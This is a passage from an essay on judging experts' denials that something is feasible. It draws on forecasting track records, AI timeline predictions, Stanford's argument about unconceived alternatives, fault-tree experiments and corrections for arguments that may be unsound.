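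Fye and colleagues (2013), whose work Kott and Perconti summarise, found much lower accuracy. Only 14% of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. Their test was stricter, because the event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 succeeded only if the event came between 2004 and 2016. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, however early. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, that quantitative methods were best at predicting when, and that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. If that holds generally, an expert's "it won't happen" deserves somewhat more trust than an expert's "it won't happen before 2040", though a denial with no time limit is also much harder to establish.

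Only two of the older studies come close to testing denials directly. In 1981 a group of forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Kott and Perconti do not say how many of the five errors were denials, so anywhere from 44% to 100% of the denials could have been correct. The larger study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), compared Americans' predictions with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to it. Predictions that things would stay as they were did about as well as predictions of change, and expertise in the subject made no difference. These results count against deferring to specialists, and equally against assuming that skeptics are more often wrong.

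Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concludes that we can learn surprisingly little from past forecasts at ranges of ten years or more. Many are too vague to check. One from 1983 predicted that large corporate farms would not make up "a significant number of farms" by 2000, without defining "large" or "significant". Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and they often had little reason to try hard because nobody planned to check their forecasts. Muehlhauser also commissioned a study, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which aimed to verify at least 400 old forecasts, but he found its results hard to learn from as well.

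His complaint about missing baselines matters most for judging skeptics. A score of 76% might be excellent or mediocre, depending on how well an ordinary well-read person would have done on the same questions. In a review of well-known futurists, the blogger Dan Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect score, which he attributed to Caplan's habit of making very conservative predictions and taking the other side of bad bets. A skeptic with a perfect record may have good judgement, or may have denied only things that were obviously impossible, such as perpetual motion machines.

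### The AI predictions and the wrong column

The best-known study of early AI forecasts, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), contains a mistake that people still repeat. The study used 257 predictions about AI that researchers had collected, all made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for machines with human-level ability, and Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's.

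But their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they used recorded how each prediction had been justified, and that "expert authority" seems to have meant an appeal to expert intuition. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore appear on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by who had made them, the groups were small, but their timelines differed. Predictions of 10 to 25 years ahead made up 54% of those from people working specifically on general AI, 27% of those from other AI researchers and 13% of those from people outside AI and futurism.

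*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, still reports that expert predictions are indistinguishable from non-expert ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the study only for the clustering of predictions at 15 to 25 years, and warns that the dataset is limited.

The database also contained 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI. They show that some people were much too optimistic, but not that optimists erred more often than pessimists, because in 2012 only predictions of an early date could have failed, and one such as "not before 2100" could not yet be proved wrong.

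AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) argues that two selection effects also skew the record of AI predictions, because optimists are more likely to enter the field and people are more likely to publish a prediction of something soon. AI Impacts guessed that the first effect could shift the typical predicted date by around two decades and the second by less than one. These effects made the recorded experts too optimistic, whereas the selection effect in the stories about Rutherford and Wright made experts look too pessimistic.

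### Choosing the comparison class

A base rate belongs to a *comparison class*, the set of past cases that one treats as similar to the present one. To see how much depends on the choice, take a single denial and suppose again that experts deny 40% of what will work and 98% of what won't. The starting odds multiplied by 0.40/0.98 give the odds afterwards:

| Comparison class | Before the denial | After the denial |
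|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 invented proposals | 5% | 2% |
| Kahn and Wiener's whole list | 45% | 25% |
| Their forecasts in computers and communication | 80% | 62% |

The same denial from the same expert can therefore leave a 2% or a 62% chance that the denial is wrong. The lower rows probably overstate how much one should doubt the expert, since the items an expert would deny are likely to be the weaker ones on the list, such as hibernation. They also count only what had happened by 2000, which is narrower than what was feasible.

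People tend to pick the reference class that gives the answer they already favour. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about whether AI will transform society are fundamentally disagreements about how technology has developed in the past. For example, Kurzweil took much of his historical data from the physicist Theodore Modis and saw exponential growth in it, while Modis saw the middle of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens. Modis later fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%. He had called that forecast notional, and one miss does not vindicate Kurzweil, but it shows that the first half of a curve is a poor guide to where it will level off.

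The safest protection is to write the class down before looking up how its members turned out, using only features that were visible when the experts spoke. "Engines that expel nothing" is a good class, but "ideas that were ahead of their time" is useless because nobody can tell that an idea is ahead of its time until it works. The expert's grounds are usually the best feature to sort by. A denial based on the conservation of momentum belongs with denials of the EmDrive, and one based on a survey of known designs belongs with Newcomb's.

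After that it helps to ask whether the experts have had practice. Armstrong and Sotala collected research on when expert judgement is good, and quick feedback stood out among the conditions. A patent examiner who has rejected hundreds of engines has learned from the results, unlike an astronomer asked about his first aeroplane. Armstrong and Sotala also say that people predict progress fairly well when it needs only steady work, but not when it needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. In 2012 they thought its age suggested that a proof was probably not close.

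Often two or three reference classes will seem equally reasonable. Averaging their results hides the disagreement, so it is better to calculate the chance of danger with each class and see whether the decision changes. If the classes give 2% and 25%, a precaution worth taking at 2% is justified either way, and there is no need to settle which figure is right. But if the precaution is worth taking only above 10%, the decision depends on the choice of class, and it is more useful to argue about that than about the expert's reputation.

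## Whether experts can know they have considered every possibility

An expert may know the base rate, or how often denials like his have failed, and still not know whether his own list of possibilities is complete. The philosopher Kyle Stanford raised this problem for scientific theories in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argued that scientists who study the remoter parts of nature usually cannot tell whether they have thought of every serious explanation of their evidence, and that history suggests they have not. He calls this the problem of *unconceived alternatives*, which are possibilities that fit the evidence but that nobody has yet thought of.

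### Clearing all the suspects but one

Stanford criticizes eliminative inference, which can be sound. *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record* (Magnus 2009) gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects. If the detective knows that nobody else was there and the evidence clears four of the suspects, the fifth is guilty. A physicist who studies what matter is made of has no comparable list of all the possible theories.

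Stanford's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, quotes two early statements of the worry. John Stuart Mill wrote in the nineteenth century that two conflicting hypotheses can both fit the known facts tolerably well, and that there are "probably a thousand more" that our minds are not equipped to conceive. The French physicist Pierre Duhem used the example of light, which should travel faster in water than in air if it consists of particles, and more slowly if it consists of waves. An experiment by Léon Foucault favoured waves, but Duhem asked why light had to be one or the other: "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" Physicists later adopted a third account, quantum theory, in which light behaves in both ways.

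In the 1970s Lawrence Sklar used the term *transient underdetermination* for cases where current evidence supports two theories about equally but later evidence could separate them. Suppose someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. You can't tell which from the total, but you could by looking in the bag. Bas van Fraassen added in 1989 that scientists who accept the best explanation they have thought of may be choosing the best of a "bad lot", because they may not have thought of the true one.

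Sklar and van Fraassen more or less took it for granted that such alternatives exist. Stanford looked for historical evidence. His argument has four steps:

1. Scientists often accept a fundamental theory because they have eliminated its rivals.
2. This is reliable only if they have considered all the plausible rivals.
3. Past scientists repeatedly failed to do so. Their evidence supported other theories about equally well, which later scientists came to accept, but nobody had thought of them yet.
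4. Scientists today are probably in the same position.

Stanford concludes that we should use such theories as tools without believing they are literally true. The third step needs the most evidence, and he takes his from the study of heredity.

### Three theories of heredity

In 1868 Charles Darwin published his "provisional hypothesis of pangenesis". According to Novick and Scholl's *Presume It Not*, he proposed that every cell of the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which circulate, multiply by dividing and collect in the reproductive organs. The offspring would inherit these gemmules, which would direct its growth. The hypothesis explained why children resemble their parents and how some animals regrow a lost limb. It also explained how a trait could skip generations, since gemmules might lie dormant, and how parents could pass on traits they had acquired during life, which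 Darwin believed they did.

In Darwin's theory of pangenesis, the parent's body causes the child's. The parent's nose, for example, gives off gemmules that build the child's nose. Darwin did not see that both noses might instead be effects of a common cause, some material that passes down the family and shapes each body in turn. This is roughly what modern genetics holds, and it would have explained the resemblance just as well. He failed to grasp the idea even when his cousin Francis Galton proposed a version of it. Privately he was confident in his own theory, and told the botanist Joseph Hooker that if pangenesis was stillborn it would "at some future time reappear".

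Galton had tested the theory in 1871 by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours. If gemmules travelled in the blood, the transfusions should have affected the rabbits' young, but they didn't. Darwin replied that he had never said anything about blood. Galton then proposed that a fertilised egg contains a store of hereditary elements, and that a few develop into the body while the rest stay latent and pass to the next generation. He wrote of "the fallacy of reckoning inheritance in the usual way, from parents to offspring". His biographer Karl Pearson, in *Life of Francis Galton*, thought that reverence for Darwin had kept Galton from going further: "He saw the light but authority was too great".

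*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarises other possibilities that Galton missed, drawing on Stanford's book. The effect of a hereditary element might depend on which other elements are present, and the hereditary material might encode an organ without turning into one. The German biologist August Weismann separated the hereditary material from the rest of the body more sharply than Galton had. But he did not conceive of a way for specialised cells, such as muscle cells, to keep complete copies of it, as nearly all of them do.

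These men did miss what later biologists accepted, but it is less clear whether their colleagues made the same mistake. Novick and Scholl found that biologists mostly received pangenesis coolly. The critic George Henry Lewes praised the theory's explanatory power but complained that "all its elements are inferences". The Italian botanist Federico Delpino listed four unknowns it depended on, beginning with the existence of the gemmules. Both wanted evidence, beyond the theory's explanatory success, that the proposed cause existed and could do what Darwin said. Some of what Darwin's generation failed to imagine was also already in print. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, two years before pangenesis, but biologists paid them little attention until 1900.

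By the 1940s biologists could meet Lewes's standard. Oswald Avery and two colleagues extracted a substance that gave one strain of bacteria the inherited traits of another. Enzymes that destroy protein or RNA left its effect intact, while enzymes that destroy DNA abolished it. This was also an eliminative inference, but over the contents of a test tube, which is much closer to a manor with five suspects. (Some chemists still suspected that a trace of protein had survived.)

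### A record of theories and a record of theorists

Stanford's argument resembles an older one, the *pessimistic induction*, which philosophers usually credit to Larry Laudan. Magnus sets the two side by side:

| | Pessimistic induction | Stanford's induction |
|---|---|---|
| The past | Successful theories typically turned out to be false | Scientists typically failed to conceive of alternatives to their successful theories |
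| The present | Our successful theories will probably turn out to be false | Our scientists are probably failing in the same way |
| The conclusion | We should not believe our best theories | We should not believe them insofar as they rest on elimination |

A defender of science can answer the pessimistic induction by saying that today's theories are better tested than the old ones. The philosopher Peter Lipton compared this to natural selection, arguing that the elimination of unfit theories is a reason to expect the survivors to be fit. Magnus points out that selection can only choose among variants that have arisen. Better theories therefore do not show that scientists have become better at thinking of alternatives.

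This makes Stanford's version more useful for judging an expert's denial. Rutherford was right about proton beams, but he had not considered every way to release atomic energy.

Magnus (2006), in *What's new about the new induction?*, had argued that Stanford was only restating familiar philosophical puzzles. He later defended the argument in a limited form, for theories that scientists accept by elimination without good reason to think that they have considered every serious rival. He still rejects the sweeping version, and uses Einstein's relativity to show why. Relativity makes moving clocks run slow by a fraction of about v²/2c², where v is the clock's speed and c the speed of light. For the Earth's motion round the Sun, at 30 kilometres a second, that is

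(30 / 300,000)² / 2 = 5 × 10⁻⁹

or five parts in a billion. No observation available in 1785 could have told relativity from Newton's mechanics. But nothing then known made relativity worth considering either, so a physicist of 1785 would have been right to dismiss it if anybody had proposed it. Magnus concludes that an alternative accepted later was not always a serious one earlier.

This is fair to the physicist, since nobody can be blamed for ignoring an idea that had nothing in its favour. It is less reassuring to someone worried about a machine, because whether the machine works doesn't depend on how reasonable its principle would have seemed a century earlier.

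### Whether a community does better than its members

Stanford's main examples are three scientists who worked within a span of about 25 years. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber objected in 2008 that a scientific community may find alternatives that its individual members miss. Godfrey-Smith thought eliminative inference depends unusually heavily on a reasonably large community with the right incentives. Ruhmkorff adds that, by historical standards, other scientists quickly filled all the gaps Stanford identifies.

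The discovery of nuclear fission shows how well ruling out alternatives can work and how it can fail. In 1934 Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced an unknown radioactive substance. Chemical tests showed that it was not uranium or any of several slightly lighter elements, so the group inferred that it was probably element 93, which would be heavier than any known element. Within months the German chemist Ida Noddack objected that they should have ruled out all the known elements, because the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. Nobody, including Noddack, tested her suggestion. In December 1938 Fermi received a Nobel Prize, partly for the supposed new elements. That same month Hahn and Strassmann found that uranium turned into barium, which is little more than half as heavy.

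Physicists did correct the error after four and a half years, but Ida Noddack had already suggested the right explanation, nuclear fission, and the others had ignored it. Fission, which Fermi's group missed, was also the route to a chain reaction that Szilard was looking for. He had wanted £2,000 to test every element and could not raise it, while several well-equipped laboratories were bombarding uranium in search of something else.

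The philosopher Finnur Dellsén has argued that the absence of known rivals supports a theory only to the extent that scientists would have found a rival if there were one. This depends on how the community works and how long it has had to look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of a serious rival before anyone looks. If a search would find an existing rival 90% of the time and finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to

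(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If something has a 50% chance of existing, and a search would find it only 10% of the time if it did exist, a failed search lowers that chance only to 47%. The same reasoning applies to possible mechanisms. In early 1938 nobody knew of an element that would sustain a chain reaction, but hardly anybody had searched for one, so this was weak evidence that none existed.

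Experts can also search for decades and still examine only a narrow range of possibilities. Physicists began testing materials for superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance at low temperatures, in 1911. By 1973 they had found a compound that superconducted at 23 degrees above absolute zero, and many thought the limit was not much higher. But they had mostly tested metals and alloys, so their results were much weaker evidence about ceramics. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found superconductivity at about 35 degrees in a ceramic, and within a year other physicists had passed 90 degrees with a related one.

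### Who can afford to look

Stanford replied to Godfrey-Smith that scientific communities have become worse at exploring alternatives. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, blames three changes. First, science became a profession. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most researchers had private means or a patron and could pursue whatever interested them, but professional scientists depended on their colleagues' opinion of their work. Second, after the Second World War, governments began to fund research through peer-reviewed proposals, so scientists had to persuade a panel of colleagues before they started. Third, the growth of large projects put younger scientists under senior ones who had grants to protect.

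Vannevar Bush made the case for this funding system in the same year that he dismissed long-range rockets. He wanted to protect "the free play of free intellects". Luis Alvarez, who won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1968, later said that no group of peers would have approved his 72-inch bubble chamber, a particle detector. Bush's proposal led to the National Science Foundation, an American funding agency. In a survey of its applicants, two thirds thought the agency was unlikely to fund high-risk exploratory research.

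Stanford also cites figures from the National Institutes of Health, which fund American medical research. The median age at which a researcher with a PhD won a first major grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Investigators under 40 received more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 and fewer than 17% in 2003. (In 2013 the institutes' charitable foundation announced a prize for a "promising young scientist" who could be as old as 52.)

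Experiments on reviewers support the same conclusion. Mahoney (1977) found that journal referees rated a manuscript's methods more highly when its conclusions agreed with their own theoretical views. Resch and colleagues (2000) sent reviewers invented studies of medical treatments, and the reviewers rated the conventional treatments more highly even when the evidence was equally strong.

This evidence shows that scientists have less freedom to pursue odd ideas, but it doesn't measure how many alternatives they miss. The age figures may partly reflect longer training and an older workforce. Stanford's own examples also weaken his argument, because Darwin and Galton had independent means and were free to pursue odd ideas, yet he uses them as examples of scientists who failed to imagine alternatives. He admits that it is hard to weigh the loss of freedom against the growth in the size and diversity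 of scientific communities, but concludes that these communities have become more vulnerable overall.

His evidence is more useful for judging a particular denial, where an outsider can ask who would have funded the work that could have refuted it. In *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*, Dellsén discusses Stanford's suggestion that people who believe current theories have little reason to encourage radical alternatives. If Dellsén's argument about missing rivals is right, they do have a reason, because a lack of rivals doesn't support their theories if nobody dared to look for any.

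Michael Devitt, another critic, argues that scientific methods have improved, largely through new instruments, so past failures are a poor guide to the present. Instruments do help, as the spectroscope did in showing what stars are made of. But what they detect also depends on what their users expect. In one experiment, Fermi's group covered its uranium with aluminium foil to block the metal's ordinary radiation. The foil also blocked the fragments of splitting nuclei, which the detector would otherwise have registered.

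### How many alternatives are left

Ruhmkorff accepts that individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives, but denies that this shows there are alternatives left to notice, just as people's failure to spot tigers would not show that there are always tigers around. Stanford's sample cannot settle the question because he studied successive theories about the same thing. At most one of them can be true, so all the others were bound to look like failures.

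Suppose that a subject allows only five serious theories, each equally likely at the start to be the right one. Once scientists have accepted and then rejected four, the fifth must be right. If the subject allows 1,000, the fifth has a 1 in 996 chance of being right. The history is the same in both cases, so how much confidence it justifies in the current theory depends on how many theories the subject allows.

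Ruhmkorff admits that defenders of science have not shown that the list is short. In a later paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, he complains that it is unclear which parts of science the argument covers. In *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, Buonocore, Margoni and Pero also conclude that the argument's strength varies from case to case.

An outsider can often judge roughly how many routes there are to an effect, because the number depends on how broadly the effect is described. There are few ways to get net energy by firing protons at lithium, many ways to release energy from nuclei, and a great many ways to damage a city. Experts who deny the broadest claims therefore need to have considered the most routes, and they seldom have.

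### What survives a change of theory

Anjan Chakravartty agrees that scientists miss alternatives but thinks this does little harm. In *What you don't know can't hurt you*, Chakravartty (2007) writes, "Anyone for whom this is news has clearly not been paying attention." He thinks the important questions are whether parts of today's theories will survive and whether we can identify those parts now.

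Kyle Stanford doubts that anyone can tell, except in hindsight, which parts of a theory will survive. Anjan Chakravartty proposes judging this in advance by whether scientists know a property well enough to manipulate things with it. Physicists from J. J. Thomson to Niels Bohr held very different theories of the electron, but all believed it had negative charge, and they could use that charge to move electrons. Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected light likewise remained in use after physicists gave up his belief that light was a vibration in an invisible ether. By Chakravartty's test, nineteenth-century theories of heredity deserved little trust, because nobody could manipulate the hereditary particles they proposed, such as Darwin's gemmules.

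This is a good reason to believe an expert about the behaviour of things the expert can control, but it gives no reason to think that a list of routes is complete. Rutherford could manipulate protons as well as anyone alive, and what he knew about them is still accepted, but he could not infer from it what neutrons would do in uranium. Chakravartty's title, "What You Don't Know Can't Hurt You", may be right about the dispute over theories, but people exposed to a machine that experts have called impossible can be badly harmed by what they don't know.

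### From explanations to devices

Stanford discusses explanations of what happens, whereas a denial of feasibility is about ways of making something happen. The reasoning is similar when the expert has ruled out only the known routes, but at most one of several rival theories can be true, while more than one route can work. A scientist who has overlooked ten rival theories may still have accepted the true one, but an expert who has overlooked ten routes is right only if all ten fail.

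On the other hand, an engineer can sometimes cover the overlooked routes with a physical limit. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that the temperatures between which a heat engine works set a ceiling on its efficiency, whatever its design. In the modern form, an engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin (327°C) and gives off waste heat at 300 kelvin (27°C) can turn into work at most

1 − 300/600 = 50%

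of the heat it takes in. The rule has held for steam turbines and jet engines, which nobody had built in Carnot's time. It doesn't cover fuel cells, which turn chemical energy directly into electricity. So "no heat engine will beat 50% at these temperatures" is a safe denial, but "nobody will get more than half of a fuel's energy as electricity" is not.

Such limits come from the fundamental theories that Stanford distrusts, and here Chakravartty's reply helps. The conservation of energy survived when Einstein's physics replaced Newton's. But Einstein had also added mass to the accounts, and a single gram of mass is equivalent to

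0.001 × (3 × 10⁸)² = 9 × 10¹³ joules

or about 21,000 tons of TNT. A physicist of 1900 who relied on the conservation of energy was relying on a law that still stands, but would have left out the largest source of energy in any lump of metal. A limit covers unknown routes only if the expert applies it to a complete set of accounts.

Engineers also have quicker tests than people who study the distant past. A working device proves that it is feasible, whereas Newton's theory succeeded for two centuries despite being false. But a failed test rules out only one way of building the device, so testing guards better against wrongly claiming that something works than against wrongly claiming that it can't.

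The standards that Lewes and Delpino applied to gemmules also apply to a proposed route. Each ingredient should exist, and there should be evidence that it can do its part, beyond the hope that the route will work. In 1933 Szilard knew of neutrons but not of an element that could sustain a chain reaction. Lewes was willing to let people use pangenesis to guide research without believing it, and Szilard's idea deserved the same treatment.

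### Obstacles and defences nobody thought of

Stanford's argument applies to obstacles as well as routes, though people who use it against a denial sometimes apply it only to routes. Someone who proposes a route may not have thought of everything that could go wrong. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within twenty years. The fuel turned out to escape from magnetic fields in ways physicists had not foreseen, and nobody had controlled fusion energy by 1975.

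Some hidden obstacles only delay a project. In September 1944 the first large plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, lost power and shut down within hours of starting up. Xenon-135, a product of fission, was absorbing neutrons thousands of times more readily than uranium does. John Wheeler, a physicist on the project, had worried that a fission product might do this, but nobody knew which one or how strongly. Fortunately, the engineers had built 2,004 fuel channels instead of the 1,500 the physicists had asked for, and filling the extra ones solved the problem.

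Defences can also surprise the people who plan an attack. In the first week after British anti-aircraft guns moved to the coast in July 1944, they shot down 17% of the flying bombs that came within reach. By the last week of August they were shooting down 74%, with the help of radar and shells that burst near their targets. Britain had no such defence against the V-2, which fell faster than sound. Both weapons worked, but a forecast of the damage that ignored new defences would have been badly wrong about the flying bombs and not about the V-2.

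Whether unknown routes or unknown obstacles matter more depends partly on whether the claim concerns one route or any route. As an invented example, suppose that a route has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of working. The route then has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance. If there is also a 50% chance that a hidden obstacle blocks it, this falls to 17%. Now suppose that there are ten such routes:

| | Chance that at least one of ten routes works |
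|---|---|
| Each route has its own possible hidden obstacle | 1 − 0.826¹⁰ ≈ 85% |
| One possible obstacle would block all ten | 0.5 × (1 − 0.651¹⁰) ≈ 49% |

The table assumes that the routes otherwise succeed or fail independently. If the routes share a difficult step, both figures are too high. Someone who expects a danger from AI or anything else because it could happen in so many ways should therefore look for what those ways have in common. A skeptic who names a shared obstacle has a much better argument than one who finds a different fault in each route.

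## Giving a probability to what is not on the list

People often admit that their list is incomplete and still give too little probability to whatever is missing. A *catch-all* is the hypothesis "something not on our list". Stanford's argument is a reason to give the catch-all some probability, but anyone who has to act on a denial needs to know roughly how much. There are several ways to estimate this, each needing a different kind of evidence.

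### The car that would not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people allow for missing items. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Theirs had six named branches for why a car might not start (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because the car wouldn't start, and estimated how many delays each branch caused. Some saw a tree with three of the six named branches removed. The researchers told everyone in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities.

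Anyone who fully allowed for the missing branches would have moved their share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

| Who answered | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the short tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
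| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. This is a little harsh, because in the matching comparison mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while students moved about 16%. Chance may explain part of the difference, since the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people. Still, the mechanics who saw the short tree gave "other" less than half of what it should have had. A second study found that people who saw a short tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all, so leaving out causes can make the overall risk look smaller.

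Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of the missing causes, they may assign them to a branch that is still listed (a dead starter can look like a dead battery), or they may trust the researchers to have listed everything important, which would be fairly sensible.

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argue that such explanations cannot account for the whole effect. They think people start by giving every listed item an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. Each share is 14% with seven branches and 25% with four, which is 1.75 times as much. The students' probability for "other" was 1.8 times as high on the first short tree, almost exactly as equal shares predict, but 2.9 times as high on the second, so equal shares do not explain the whole effect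 either.

If Fox and Clemen are right, a list can also make people overestimate a danger. When a form offers "no catastrophe" and nine kinds of catastrophe, people's answers shift towards a 90% chance of catastrophe. With only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" to choose from, they shift towards 50%. So a skeptic may underrate a danger because the list of routes is short, and a worried person may overrate it because someone has split one route into six.

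Fox and Clemen found that knowledge of the subject reduces the bias but does not remove it, and *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found the same. Even leading experts in decision analysis showed the bias. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that it persists when people are asked for a range instead of a single figure. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated a 2003 experiment and found further evidence of the bias, but also found that it depends on context more than expected.

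A more practical remedy is to check for the kinds of things experts usually leave out. Slovic and colleagues collected several, including human error, slow cumulative damage, and a single event that disables systems meant to be independent. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Checking for these omissions turns part of the catch-all into named branches, which people find easier to take seriously.

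### When the argument may be unsound

A calculation can also leave something out, but an expert who reports a probability has usually worked it out as if the argument were sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to correct for this. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound. If X happens, the argument is either sound or unsound, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

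The probability of two things together is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. This gives

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The expert has supplied only P(X | A). Suppose that this is 0.1%, that the argument has a 95% chance of being sound, and that X has a 10% chance if it is unsound. Then

P(X) = 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00095 + 0.005 ≈ 0.6%

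This total is six times the expert's figure, and about 84% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. Even if the expert refined the calculation until the 0.1% became zero, the total would still be 0.5%.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, an error could just as easily make an expert's figure too high as too low, but when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. The correction hardly changes moderate estimates: if the expert had said 20%, the same doubts would lower it to 19.5%. It matters again for estimates near certainty, so an inventor who was 99.9% sure that a machine would work would drop to about 95%.

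The result depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows well. With the expert's figure fixed at 0.1%, the total is:

| Chance that the argument is unsound | If X then has a 1% chance | If X then has a 10% chance | If X then has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.15% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 0.28% | 2.1% | 10% |

Ord and colleagues use records of scientific error to estimate the chance that an argument is unsound. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. According to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws must be higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly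 from rounding and copying. Such errors often don't change the conclusion, so 11% would be too high an estimate of the chance that an argument is unsound.

It is easier to estimate the chance of failure in parts. Ord and colleagues separate the theory (the law of gravity, say), the model (which planets to include when tracing an asteroid), and the calculation. If errors in the calculation are independent of the rest,

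P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

With made-up probabilities of 99%, 95% and 99%, the argument has about a 93% chance of being sound. The model deserves the most attention here, as it did with Castle Bravo. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord and colleagues blame Kelvin's mistake on his leaving out radioactivity, although England and colleagues had corrected that story a year earlier. The paper therefore misexplains one of its examples of a flawed argument, but its conclusion still holds.

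The chance of X if the argument is unsound is harder to estimate. A reasonable starting point is the probability one would have given X without the argument, since a worthless argument shouldn't change it. For a proposed invention, this could be the base rate for similar proposals. Using 50% just because nobody knows would make almost anything look dangerous.

A safety study of a particle collider in New York State shows why. Physicists had considered whether it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. It needed about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was

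1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

or more than a million times the estimated risk. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw. The safety case relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural cosmic rays, but if the Earth hadn't survived, nobody would be here to notice. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The argument had been unsound and the collider was still safe, as far as anyone could tell.

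Extremely small estimates deserve the most suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking in Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose his argument had only a one in a billion chance of being wrong and, if it was wrong, disaster had only a one in a billion chance. The product, 10⁻¹⁸, is still 10²² times as large as his figure. People can justify tiny probabilities for lotteries because the organisers print the tickets and know how many there are.

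A second argument helps if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Mangano and Steven Giddings argued that any black holes would evaporate, that those that didn't would probably keep their electric charge and so be detectable in nature, and that even stable, neutral ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only 0.25%, and the 0.6% in the earlier example falls to about 0.12%. If both rely on the same mistaken assumption, the second adds very little, as with the extra cooling systems at Browns Ferry.

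Some critics thought this reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. That reply works only where there is no reason to connect the action with the disaster, so a collider or a new weapon needs its own assessment.

### Counting the routes that only one person named

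If many people have each suggested a route, their suggestions are evidence of how many routes nobody has suggested. Alan Turing developed a method for using this kind of evidence while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and I. J. Good, who had worked with him, published it in 1953.

Suppose that a committee collects 40 reports, each naming one way to break into a vault, and that 12 of the routes appear in only one report. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will name a new route is

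12 / 40 = 30%

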